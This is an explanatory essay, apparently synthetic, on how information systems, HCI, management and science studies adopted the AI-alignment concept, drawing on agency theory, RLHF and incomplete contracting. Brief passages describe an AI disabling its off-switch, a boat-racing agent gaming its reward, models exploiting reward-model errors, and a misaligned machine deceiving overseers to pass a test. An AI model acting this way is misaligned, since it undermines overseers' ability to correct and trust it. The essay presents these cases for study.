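# How Information Systems, HCI, Management and Science Studies Took Up AI Alignment Before and After 2022

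## What alignment means in machine learning

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals or values that its designers, its users or society intend. The term comes from machine learning, the branch of computing in which systems learn from data, and has since spread to four other disciplines. Information systems (IS) is the business-school discipline that studies how organizations build, adopt and use information technology. Management research studies how organizations divide work, make decisions and hold people to account. Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computers and designs new ways for them to do so. Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make scientific knowledge and technology, and whose interests the results reflect. Some of these fields already used the word "alignment" in other senses, which had a separate history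 from the machine learning idea. IS scholars used it for the fit between a firm's business strategy and its technology, and management scholars who worked with agency theory used it for bringing an employee's interests into line with an employer's.

### From Wiener to the research agendas of the 2010s

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), described the alignment problem before it had that name, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He worried that a machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so, and that criticism would then come too late. People who use a machine that they cannot stop in time therefore need to know beforehand that the goal they have given it is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In one of his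 examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsalable stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine learns strategy from war games whose scoring rules differ from what the country wants, and wins by those rules at the cost of national survival.

The word "aligned" entered the discussion in 2014, when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, used it in a comment on an online debate about AI risk. Russell was writing about machines that maximize a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. He argued that if the score depends on only some of the things a machine can affect, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the score counts against doing so. If people care about one of those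 neglected things, the best-scoring outcome may be terrible.

In a follow-up essay for Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists, Russell complained that AI researchers worked on maximizing the utility function but took the function itself as given. Russell wanted the field to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", and suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes a person's behavior and infers the goals that would explain it, as one way to begin. A household robot that observes its owner making coffee every morning would learn that the owner values coffee, but would not adopt having coffee as its own goal. Russell did not expect this to be easy, since people are inconsistent and weak-willed and their values vary from place to place.

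The position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016. It traces the phrase to writings by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Jessica Taylor and colleagues, and Paul Christiano about highly capable systems that did not yet exist. Yudkowsky and Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) credits this period with turning philosophical speculation into a research field, and singles out two proposals. Russell proposed a machine that remains uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to leave its off-switch alone, because a person who reaches for the switch probably knows something the machine does not, whereas a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable the switch, because it achieves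 nothing when it is off. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which trains systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge directly by having people and AI helpers break the tasks into smaller ones.

### A misspecified objective

All of this work addressed the gap between what people want from a system and what they tell it to optimize. For example, a company that uses software to screen job applications wants to know which applicants would do the job well, but it does not know how the people it rejected would have performed. It does have a record of whom its recruiters hired, so its developers train a model to predict the recruiters' decisions instead.

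Suppose two equally able groups applied in equal numbers in the past, and recruiters hired 30 percent of one and 10 percent of the other. If group membership is the model's only input, predicting 0.3 for the first group and 0.1 for the second gives the smallest average squared error, 0.15. A model that gave everyone a score of 0.2 would treat the groups alike, but its error would be 0.16, so training favors the model that copies the recruiters. Deleting the column that records group membership helps little if schools, addresses or hobbies carry the same information, and a better algorithm would only reproduce the recruiters' decisions more accurately.

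*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) is a review by HCI and machine-learning researchers who hold that people also need help adapting to AI. It lists discriminatory hiring algorithms among the risks that make alignment matter. It also describes a distinction that technical researchers had adopted by then between outer alignment, which means specifying the right objective, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to adopt that objective robustly. The hiring algorithms are outer failures because they do exactly what their developers trained them to do.

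### Aligned with what?

To repair the hiring model, the company has to decide what it should have asked for. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) is the standard treatment of that choice. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, divided alignment into a technical part, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. He doubted that the two could be separated cleanly enough to solve the technical part first and add the values later, as some researchers hoped. Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as possible over time, which suits moral theories that maximize some good, such as utilitarianism. It is less clear how such a system could respect a right that no amount of benefit may override.

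Gabriel also noticed that people who seemed to agree about the goal used different words for it. Wiener wrote about what we desire, a 2017 set of principles drawn up at Asilomar in California referred to human values, and a 2018 research agenda led by Jan Leike referred to the user's intentions. Gabriel distinguished six possible targets, and the hiring software would behave differently depending on which one it was aligned with.

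| Target | The system does | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | rank applicants by their likeness to past hires |
| Expressed intentions | what the person means by the instruction | find applicants who would do the job well |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behavior shows they prefer | favor the group the recruiters favored |
| Informed preferences or desires | what the person would want if rational and informed | rank as recruiters would if they knew how everyone would have performed |
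| Interests or well-being | what is objectively best for the person | serve the company's long-run good, whatever its recruiters want |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | treat applicants fairly, even at some cost to the company |

An AI system that follows instructions can fail by taking them too literally, as in the story of King Midas. A system that understands intentions avoids this, but it may need a working model of human language and culture, and a person can still intend something foolish or cruel. A machine can observe revealed preferences, which people show through their choices, but many different sets of goals fit the same behavior, and everyday behavior gives little evidence about what people want in rare events such as emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, hold preferences about how others should live, and learn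 to want less when they have had little. Counting only the preferences a person would have if informed and rational removes some of these mistakes, but those preferences can't simply be read off behavior, and a well-informed person may still have malicious aims. Aligning a system with a person's interests rules out helping them harm themselves, but stealing may be in a person's interest and still be wrong.

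Gabriel preferred values as the target because moral principles can combine the other targets and weigh one person's claims against another's. This left open which values to use and who gets to choose them. Gabriel proposed looking for a fair procedure that people with different moral beliefs could accept, rather than the one true moral theory. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) noted that research was far from this position, since most of it concerned a single human operator. Practice nevertheless moved toward preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reported that efforts to align language models relied heavily on preferences, even as researchers were coming to agree that revealed preferences were not enough.

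### RLHF and the turn of 2022

The technique behind that reliance was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that human raters prefer. Researchers had first used it in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on models that summarize text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3, the large language model of the company OpenAI. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, which is a different objective from being useful to the person typing. The procedure had three steps:

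1. About 40 contractors, known as labelers, wrote good answers to prompts. OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked several answers from the model. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores so that the probability of a labeler preferring answer A to answer B is close to σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means that labelers should prefer A about 88 percent of the time.
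3. For about 31,000 prompts, the language model wrote answers and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the language model toward higher scores. A penalty discouraged it from drifting far from the model of step 1, because the reward model is only a stand-in for the labelers and a language model can learn to exploit its errors.

The researchers called the result InstructGPT. Labelers preferred its answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but social bias did not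 improve. The main results depend on the judgment of the people whose preferences had shaped the model, although labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

Those people were a narrow group, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. They also followed written instructions from OpenAI's researchers and worked largely on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues therefore described the procedure as aligning the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, and did not claim to have captured human values in general. In terms of Gabriel's list, their declared aim was to follow the user's intention, but they trained the model on the stated preferences of other people who were paid to judge.

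On January 27, 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on the service through which other companies used its language models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) called this the first application of the company's alignment research to its product. The press adopted the vocabulary at once, and Fortune (2022) introduced Leike, by then at OpenAI, as a researcher who "focuses on The Alignment Problem". Wiener had illustrated the problem with national survival, but Fortune applied the term to a more ordinary failure, in which GPT-3 is asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and might respond with more requests of the same kind.

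ChatGPT followed in November. OpenAI (2022) trained it by the same methods as InstructGPT but collected the data slightly differently, having trainers write whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The company's account of the training did not use the word "alignment", but it linked to an account of InstructGPT that did. The public could try ChatGPT for free. This made 2022 the dividing year for scholars outside machine learning, because alignment had become something done to a product that they, their students and the organizations they studied could use.

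The older problem remained. InstructGPT's developers conceded that their approach did not directly address the difficulties of aligning systems more capable than people. In a 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Leike said that OpenAI aligned its models with RLHF. But Leike added that "we fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale", because it assumes that a human judge can tell which of two answers is better. Leike thus treated alignment as both a routine stage of training and an unsolved research problem.

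### Disagreement inside the field

Machine-learning researchers have never agreed on which of these things "alignment" means. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 articles on value alignment, meaning alignment with human values, and found that the term often lacks precision. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that much of the literature doesn't define "values" and assumes readers know what it means.

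Jha and colleagues go further and argue that the different meanings conflict. For each meaning, they ask what is being aligned and to what. "Task reliability" means aligning a model's measurable behavior with what its developers want, and InstructGPT is an example. "Social judiciousness" concerns a deployed system in its setting, which counts as misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends. "Takeover avoidance" concerns what very capable future systems might optimize for and whether they would escape human control. The hiring model predicts recruiters' decisions well, so it could be aligned in the first sense but misaligned in the second. The third sense barely applies to it.

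Jha and colleagues' leading example of a conflict is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. Reducing it makes a model more reliable and limits the spread of misinformation. A researcher worried about takeover may still object, because a model that is more accurate, including about its own situation, may be better able to deceive its overseers. One could reply that the three aims usually agree in practice, and they accept that some measures, such as filtering training data, may serve both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of task reliability. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave it to later experiments to measure whether reducing hallucination increases the capacities that matter for deception, so the size of the conflict is unknown. The confusion over terms is easier to document. The European Union's AI Act refers to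 "alignment with human intent" without separating the three meanings, even though an auditor who tests for demographic bias needs quite different methods from one who tests whether a model can copy itself to other computers.

An earlier version of the argument divides the field more finely. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organization, listed six problems that at least some people in the AI-risk community call "the Alignment Problem":

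- preventing a takeover by AI agents
- making AI reasoning intelligible to people
- getting AI to solve problems as specified
- protecting human agency
- teaching advanced agents a human utility function
- securing good long-term outcomes for society

Researchers who work on one of these aims can easily mistake it for all of alignment. Grietzer wrote that many mainstream researchers consider progress on solving problems as specified to be alignment work, while people at the core of the AI-risk community dismiss it as ordinary product improvement under a safety label. The post and the 2026 paper are not independent evidence, because Tushita Jha helped draft both. The review of 172 articles is separate evidence that people use the term "alignment" loosely, but not that the aims conflict.

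*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) draws on economics to clarify when misalignment arises, rather than which values are correct. According to the paper, misalignment can arise either because the system's objectives are misspecified or because the person and the system have different information, and either condition is enough on its own. The second condition comes from the principal-agent framework, which management scholars had applied to executives and employees long before anyone applied it to AI.

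## Older meanings of alignment in the four disciplines

By the time Stuart Russell wrote about aligned machines in 2014, IS scholars had been studying alignment for about thirty years. Management scholars and sociologists of science had used the word since the 1980s. HCI researchers did not use it as a technical term, but they had long studied how people get computers to do what they intend, and whose values a design supports.

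Some of these older ideas closely resemble AI alignment, while others share little more than the name. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether someone relies on another party that may pursue a different goal. The hiring company is in this position because its model copies past recruiters and so may pursue a different goal from the company's.

### Strategic alignment in information systems

In IS, alignment usually means strategic alignment, the fit between a firm's business strategy and its information technology (IT). The best-known account is the strategic alignment model, which John Henderson and N. Venkatraman developed at MIT's Sloan School of Management. *Strategic Alignment* (Henderson and Venkatraman, 1990) set out an early version, and the 1993 version became the usual reference. Companies had long used computers for payroll and other back-office work, and IT planners were expected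 to support whatever strategy senior managers had chosen. Henderson and Venkatraman argued that new technology could also shape the strategy. By 1993 they attributed firms' disappointing returns on IT partly to a lack of alignment between business and IT strategy.

The model has four domains, in which managers make different kinds of choices:

| Domain | What managers choose | In the hiring case |
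|---|---|---|
| Business strategy | what to sell, how to do better than competitors, which alliances to form | compete on the quality of the staff |
| IT strategy | which technologies to use, what they must do well, whether to build, buy or share them | screen applications with machine learning, built in-house |
| Organizational infrastructure and processes | reporting lines, workflows, skills | recruiters interview the applicants whom the model ranks highest |
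| IT infrastructure and processes | system architecture, development and maintenance, technical skills | a database of past applications and a team that maintains the model |

Two kinds of relationship connect the domains. Strategic fit links a firm's market position to its internal arrangements, so business strategy must fit the organization and IT strategy must fit the IT infrastructure. Functional integration links the business domains to the IT domains. The hiring company would lack strategic fit if it chose machine learning as its technology but kept its personnel records on paper. It would lack functional integration if its IT department built a tool for ranking permanent staff while the business strategy called for temporary workers.

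Henderson and Venkatraman thought that managers who adjusted the domains two at a time could make conflicting changes. They therefore described sequences of three domains. In "strategy implementation", for example, managers start from the business strategy, design an organization to carry it out, and then build the IT systems the organization needs. In "technology exploitation", they start from a new technology, revise the business strategy to take advantage of it, and then redesign the organization. Henderson and Venkatraman reserved the term "strategic alignment" for a process that connects all four domains.

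They had not yet tested whether such a process works better, but they described a company where an incomplete one had failed. Its managers had gone through technology exploitation and then strategy implementation, which together covered every domain. The managers examined the link between business strategy and organization twice, but never checked whether the IT department could turn the IT strategy into working systems. Trouble in moving from one generation of systems to the next then contributed heavily to the project's failure.

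One example in the 1990 paper involved AI. American Express issued a charge card with no preset spending limit, so purchases took longer to approve than on a competitor's credit card, and customers might have switched to the faster card. The company's strategy therefore called for an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, to speed up approvals. Henderson and Venkatraman used the case to show a firm carrying out its business strategy through technology. Their model does not address whether the program approved the right purchases.

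Strategic alignment later became one of the main topics of the discipline. Benbya, Leidner and Preston (2019), in *MIS Quarterly Research Curation on Information Systems Alignment*, reviewed the work on it in MIS Quarterly, a leading IS journal, and updated the review in 2023. They searched for "alignment" and related words such as "fit", "linkage" and "harmony", and found 67 articles. After discarding those that used the words only casually, they had 34 articles published up to July 2023, 27 of which studied whole organizations. The literature as a whole is much larger than this one journal's share. *A Meta-model of Alignment* cites a 2007 bibliography that already listed 150 papers.

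Benbya and colleagues found that IS researchers had converged on three forms of alignment. Strategic alignment concerns the fit between business strategy and IT strategy, and operational alignment concerns the fit between IT infrastructure and business processes. Social alignment concerns values, communication and shared understanding between business executives and IT executives. Social alignment sounds the most like AI alignment because it involves values, but they are the values of two groups of people rather than of a person and a machine. It could still affect the hiring model, because if the head of recruitment and the head of IT don't understand each other's work, the developers may never learn that past hiring decisions are a poor guide to who does the job well.

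Researchers have had trouble showing that alignment improves performance. A 2014 meta-analysis, which Benbya and colleagues discuss, found a positive relationship between the two across studies, but strategic alignment was associated with worse performance in some situations. A firm may put so much effort into planning that it neglects its business, or its top managers may agree on a strategy without involving the managers below them. Fitting IT closely to one strategy can also make a firm rigid when its market changes. Many IS scholars have come to see alignment as a continual process of adjustment, in which a period of misalignment can be useful.

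Strategic alignment and AI alignment are mostly homonyms, and a company can achieve either without the other. The hiring company's business strategy, recruitment department and IT systems could fit together very well while its model ranks applicants by their resemblance to past hires. Or the model could identify good employees accurately and fairly but be of no use to the business, because the company has decided to replace its staff with outside contractors. Strategic fit is a relationship among a firm's plans and resources, and it can fail even when nobody has delegated anything to a system with the wrong objective.

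### Goal alignment in agency theory

Management scholars who used agency theory studied delegation directly. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and lets the agent make some of the decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling focused on shareholders and top managers, but they noted that the same problem exists in universities, unions, government offices and all other cooperative work.

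A principal can offer incentives or pay for monitoring, which in their usage includes budget limits and operating rules as well as observation. An agent can also spend resources to guarantee good behavior, which Jensen and Meckling called bonding. Some divergence usually remains, and they called its cost to the principal the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of all three:

agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

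Suppose the hiring company spends $10,000 a year checking its recruiters' work, the recruiters spend $2,000 worth of time documenting their decisions, and their remaining poor choices cost the company $30,000. Agency costs are then $42,000. Spending another $10,000 on checks makes sense only if it lowers the other two costs by more than $10,000 in total. Perfect agreement between the recruiters' decisions and the company's interests may cost more than it is worth, which is why Jensen and Meckling held that a manager who fails to maximize a firm's value may still be part of an efficient arrangement.

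Jensen and Meckling (1976) introduced the agency problem as one of limiting divergences from the principal's interest. Kathleen Eisenhardt, a management scholar at Stanford, described it in terms of alignment in her 1989 review, *Agency Theory*, which credited them with explaining how share ownership "aligns managers' interests with those of owners". *Has Agency Theory Run its Course?* later kept this wording, describing the whole theory as a search for the most efficient contract for aligning an agent's interests with a principal's.

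In Eisenhardt's account, an agency problem arises when the two parties' goals conflict and the principal cannot easily verify what the agent is doing. This information asymmetry has two main consequences. Moral hazard is a lack of effort that the principal can't detect, as when a company scientist works on a private project that managers don't understand well enough to recognize. Adverse selection occurs when an agent misrepresents their abilities. Eisenhardt's example is a scientist who claims experience in a specialty the employer can't judge. The hiring software is supposed to solve this same problem, which is a standard case in agency theory.

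The principal has two main remedies. One is to obtain better information about the agent's behavior and pay for the behavior itself, usually through a salary. The other is to pay for results. Suppose that interviewing carefully costs a recruiter extra effort worth $300 and raises the chance of a good hire from 50 to 80 percent. The company can't tell how careful the recruiter was, but a year later it can see whether the new employee has worked out. If it pays a bonus b for each good hire, careful interviewing is worthwhile for the recruiter when

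0.8b − 300 > 0.5b

which requires a bonus of more than $1,000. The bonus aligns the recruiter's interests with the company's, but it also shifts risk to the recruiter, since one careful hire in five fails anyway and earns nothing.

Eisenhardt argued that the choice between the two remedies depends on whether it costs more to measure behavior or to measure outcomes and transfer risk to the agent. Routine work, such as a cashier's, is easy to observe and so suits a salary. Pay for results becomes less attractive when luck plays a large part, when the agent dislikes risk, or when results are hard to measure.

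The studies Eisenhardt reviewed mostly supported these predictions. Among 105 large American corporations that faced takeover attempts between 1972 and 1977, managers who owned substantial shares in their firms were less likely to resist, as the theory predicts, because owning shares brings their interests closer to the shareholders'. Eisenhardt's own research on retailing found that the nature of the job, the amount of supervision and the uncertainty of sales helped predict whether stores paid salespeople a salary or a commission. These studies show that firms often use the contracts the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence that those contracts are efficient, because researchers in this area generally assumed that firms choose efficient contracts without testing the assumption.

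Agency theory is an analogue of AI alignment. In hiring, the company is the principal, and the hiring model replaces the recruiter as the agent. Auditing the model's rankings corresponds to monitoring, and the training objective partly serves as a bonus. A recruiter who earns a bonus for every vacancy filled has a reason to hire quickly instead of well, and a model trained to predict past decisions will likewise do what its developers rewarded. Hiring quality is hard to measure in both cases because the company never observes how rejected applicants would have performed.

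The analogy is imperfect. A recruiter has interests before signing a contract, and the contract leaves them in place while making it worthwhile to serve the company too. Pay has no effect on the hiring model, whose objective comes from its developers and can be changed by retraining. Eisenhardt's agency problem also requires information asymmetry as well as conflicting goals, so a company that can see a recruiter shirking may be able to solve the problem by withholding pay. But seeing exactly how a model ranks applicants doesn't correct a wrong objective, which someone still has to change. Researchers who later formalized the link between contracts and AI alignment had to deal with such differences.

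Agency theory also offers little guidance on which goals a principal ought to have. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose criticisms Eisenhardt discusses, called it one-sided because it neglects the possibility that employers exploit workers. The hiring company could align its recruiters perfectly with its own interests and still treat applicants unfairly. Of the possible targets for alignment that Iason Gabriel lists, agency theorists studied how to serve a person's interests or intentions and largely left moral values aside.

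### Do-able problems and allies in science studies

In STS, "alignment" described work that scientists do to get research finished. Joan Fujimura, a sociologist who studied cancer laboratories, argued in a 1987 article that scientists need a problem that is "do-able", not just important or interesting, and that they make it do-able by aligning three levels of work: the experiment, the laboratory and the wider social world. The experiment consists of tasks at the bench. The laboratory has to supply the people, equipment and money for those tasks. The social world includes the funding agencies, colleagues, suppliers and employers whose support the laboratory needs. Even a brilliant experiment isn't do-able if no agency will pay for it or nobody in the laboratory knows the technique.

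Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, extended the argument from single projects to a whole field. The study drew on interviews, documents and observation in university and commercial laboratories up to 1986. A virologist told Fujimura that funders would reject any project that could not promise progress within five years. Scientists therefore wanted problems that would produce new results quickly, and a group of molecular biologists offered them a package of theory and methods. The theory was that normal genes can turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes. The methods, recombinant DNA technology, let researchers test this idea by cutting, copying and moving pieces of DNA. Once the methods were standardized, laboratories with different interests could use the package without starting from nothing.

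In 1983 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million, and by 1987 it was supporting 648 worth $103.2 million. The agency had only created the category in 1983, so some of the growth may have come from relabeling existing work. But Fujimura found that laboratories had changed their staff, equipment and research plans, and that by 1984 many researchers were joining the field mainly because others had.

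Fujimura connected this to actor-network theory, which Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and others were developing at the time. They studied how scientists build networks of allies, and they counted animals, instruments and other things as members as well as people. Much of this network-building is translation, in which scientists persuade others that the way to get what they want is to support the scientists' project. Latour titled one part of *Science in Action* (1987) "Keeping the interested groups in line", which is close to the literal sense of alignment.

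Callon's example was a project to save the scallops of St. Brieuc Bay in France. Three marine biologists had seen Japanese growers raise scallop larvae on underwater collectors, out of reach of predators, and wanted to know whether the French species would attach itself in the same way. Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, divided their efforts into four overlapping stages:

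1. In problematization, the biologists defined what everyone wanted and presented their own research as the way to get it. Fishermen wanted a lasting income, scientific colleagues wanted knowledge about scallops, and the scallops "wanted" to survive and multiply.
2. In interessement, they tried to hold the others to these roles.
3. In enrolment, they worked out how the roles would fit together and tried to get the others to accept them.
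4. In mobilization, they had to make sure that those who spoke for each group really represented it.

Any of these stages can go wrong, and the attempt in St. Brieuc Bay eventually failed. In this tradition, people have to achieve alignment and keep it up, and other participants may withdraw from it.

These ideas help to explain how the hiring company's developers arrived at the wrong objective. Predicting the recruiters' past decisions is a do-able problem because the experiment is simple (the data already exist), the laboratory (here, the IT department) has the necessary skills, and managers and recruiters will recognize the results as sensible. Predicting how well every applicant would have done the job is much closer to what the company wants, but it might require hiring some people whom the recruiters would have rejected and waiting a year or more to see how they perform. Few managers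 would pay for that. The developers may therefore produce a misaligned model because they aligned their experiment with their department and their sponsors.

Fujimura's sense of the word is thus only loosely related to AI alignment. It describes how people coordinate the work of building something, not whether the thing they build does what it should. Actor-network theory adds the issue of representation. Past hiring records stand in for the applicants in the developers' project, much as a few larvae on a collector stood in for all the scallops in the bay, and nobody has asked the applicants whether they accept the role. Other STS scholars used the verb even more broadly. The sociologist Knorr Cetina (1999) wrote that laboratories "align natural orders with social orders", meaning that they turn natural objects into forms that scientists can work with.

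### Related problems in human-computer interaction

HCI researchers addressed part of the alignment problem in the 1980s as a matter of interface design. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (1985), Hutchins, Hollan and Norman analyzed why some programs feel direct and natural while others feel like an obstacle. They described two gaps between a person and a computer. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants to do and the actions the system makes available. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to judge whether it has done what they wanted.

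Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, treated computer use as a cycle. According to *Norman's Interaction Theory*, a set of course notes from Michigan Tech, people begin with a vague goal, turn it into an intention, work out a sequence of actions and carry it out. They then perceive the new state of the system, interpret it and compare it with their goal. Failures often occur because people think in terms of their task while the system works in terms of its own operations.

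A recruiter faces a gulf of execution when they want someone who stays calm with angry customers but the hiring software only offers filters for degrees and years of experience. If the software then gives an applicant a score of 0.3, the recruiter also faces a gulf of evaluation, because the screen doesn't show whether the score predicts good work or only an earlier recruiter's decision. If the screen showed what the score predicts, the recruiter might notice that the model had the wrong objective.

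The gulfs are therefore a partial analogue. Specifying an objective for an AI system resembles crossing the gulf of execution, and checking the system's behavior resembles crossing the gulf of evaluation. But an interface designer in 1985 could usually assume that the computer would carry out a command correctly once the user had expressed it, and that assumption may fail with a trained model. The recruiter could have a perfect way to ask for calm applicants and still receive a list that reflects patterns the model learned from old decisions.

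Value sensitive design, which emerged in the 1990s, was more concerned with which values a technology should support. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), their main statement of the approach, Friedman, Kahn and Borning aimed to account for human values throughout the design process instead of adding them at the end. Designers move back and forth between three kinds of investigation. Conceptual investigations identify the people whom a technology affects and the values that may conflict. Empirical investigations study how those people understand and experience the technology. Technical investigations examine how a mechanism supports or undermines particular values, and look for alternatives. The Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design*, a short guide to the method, adds that designers can start from a value, a technology or the setting in which people will use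 it.

The method also distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. One of Friedman and colleagues' cases concerned large screens that gave office workers a "window" onto the outside world. The screens might improve the workers' well-being, but they also raised the question of privacy in public places for the people outside. Another case concerned how a web browser could obtain informed consent to cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer.

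In the hiring case, recruiters are the direct stakeholders and applicants are the indirect ones. In a conceptual investigation, the company would ask what fairness to applicants requires and how much predictive accuracy it would give up for it. In an empirical investigation, it might interview rejected applicants as well as recruiters. In a technical investigation, it could test which other inputs let the model infer group membership. The company might conclude that it shouldn't train on past decisions at all.

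This comes close to value alignment. It covers much of what Gabriel later called the normative part of the problem and combines it with technical work from the beginning. The main difference is how much control designers have over the result. In Friedman and colleagues' browser example, designers could decide what the browser told users about cookies and when it asked for consent. The hiring model's behavior also depends on what it learns from its data, so designers who agree on a definition of fairness may still not know how to train a model that satisfies it.

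## First borrowings of the AI meaning, 2014 to 2021

Between 2014 and 2021, few scholars outside machine learning wrote about alignment in Stuart Russell's sense, and most of the early exchanges involved AI researchers. A law professor and a computer scientist compared AI objectives to contracts, two OpenAI researchers asked social scientists for help, and three authors applied ideas from STS to AI safety. In 2021, two IS scholars searched their discipline's journals and found almost nothing on the subject.

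### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argued that economists and legal scholars had studied a version of the alignment problem for decades. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Gillian Hadfield taught law and economics at the University of Southern California. They started from agency theory, which studies how to get an agent to serve a principal. A complete contract would solve this problem by stating what the agent receives for every action in every situation, but real contracts are incomplete. A farmer who promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't expect to owe the peas if a hurricane destroys the crop, even though the contract doesn't mention hurricanes.

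In reinforcement learning, the reward function plays the part of the contract. It assigns a number to every action in every situation, and its designers cannot foresee them all. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system scored well by circling around targets without ever finishing the race. Most of the reasons why contracts are incomplete have a counterpart in AI:

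| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| People can't think of every situation | Designers overlook things that matter | Nobody considered applicants returning from parental leave |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering is costly | Developers ignore jobs that rarely fall vacant |
| Courts can't verify some facts | Nobody knows how to train a system on some goals | The company never sees how rejected applicants would have performed |
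| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | Developers will retrain the model once new employees have worked for a year |
| The parties expect a court to fill gaps | Designers expect a third party to fill gaps | An outside auditor will decide disputed cases |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers should therefore plan for a reward function that leaves things out, and economists had several results on how to handle the same problem in contracts.

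One result is that when a principal can measure only some parts of a job, rewarding those parts can make the overall outcome worse. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly works 30 hours a week, half on preparing pupils for tests and half on teaching them to solve unfamiliar problems. If an hour of test preparation is worth 1 to the school and an hour of problem-solving is worth 3, the week is worth 15 + 45 = 60. A bonus for test scores might persuade the teacher to work 40 hours, all on test preparation, which would be worth only 40. The school does better without the bonus, even though test scores are easy to measure. Likewise, a self-driving car with a large reward for speed may neglect cooperation with other drivers, which is hard to reward. A smaller reward for speed might produce better driving overall.

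Economists also found that when a contract can't cover everything, it sometimes helps to sell the business to the agent, who then bears the full consequences of each decision. For an AI system, the equivalent is a reward that reflects the wider results of its work. Software that tags photographs on a social network might also earn rewards for the network's size and advertising revenue, and lose them for bad press. Google's software had tagged Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all of these measures. The idea suits the hiring case less well, because much of the harm from an unfair model falls on rejected applicants and has little effect on the company's profits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledged a similar limit, that even a perfect market gives little weight to people who start with little.

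Their suggestions for future systems that might resist correction were more speculative. An employer can sometimes identify able applicants by asking for a qualification that less able people find too hard to obtain. Similarly, a machine's willingness to ask for human guidance might be a sign of alignment, because a misaligned machine loses more when people overrule it. But a capable misaligned machine could pass this test by asking only about decisions on which it already agreed with people.

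As with agency theory, the analogy is weakest where it depends on the agent's own interests. People sometimes leave gaps in contracts to keep information to themselves, but an AI system has nothing to bargain for at the start. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield replied that a conflict can still arise once training begins with a flawed reward function, because the system then pursues that function instead of what its designers wanted.

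Punishment also works differently for machines. In an example from earlier work on AI accidents, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention vases either would walk around it, to avoid paying for the damage, losing work or feeling ashamed. Law and custom fill the gap in the mover's contract, but their penalties don't directly affect a robot. The proposed solution was a machine that predicts whether a community would condemn an action and counts that condemnation as a loss.

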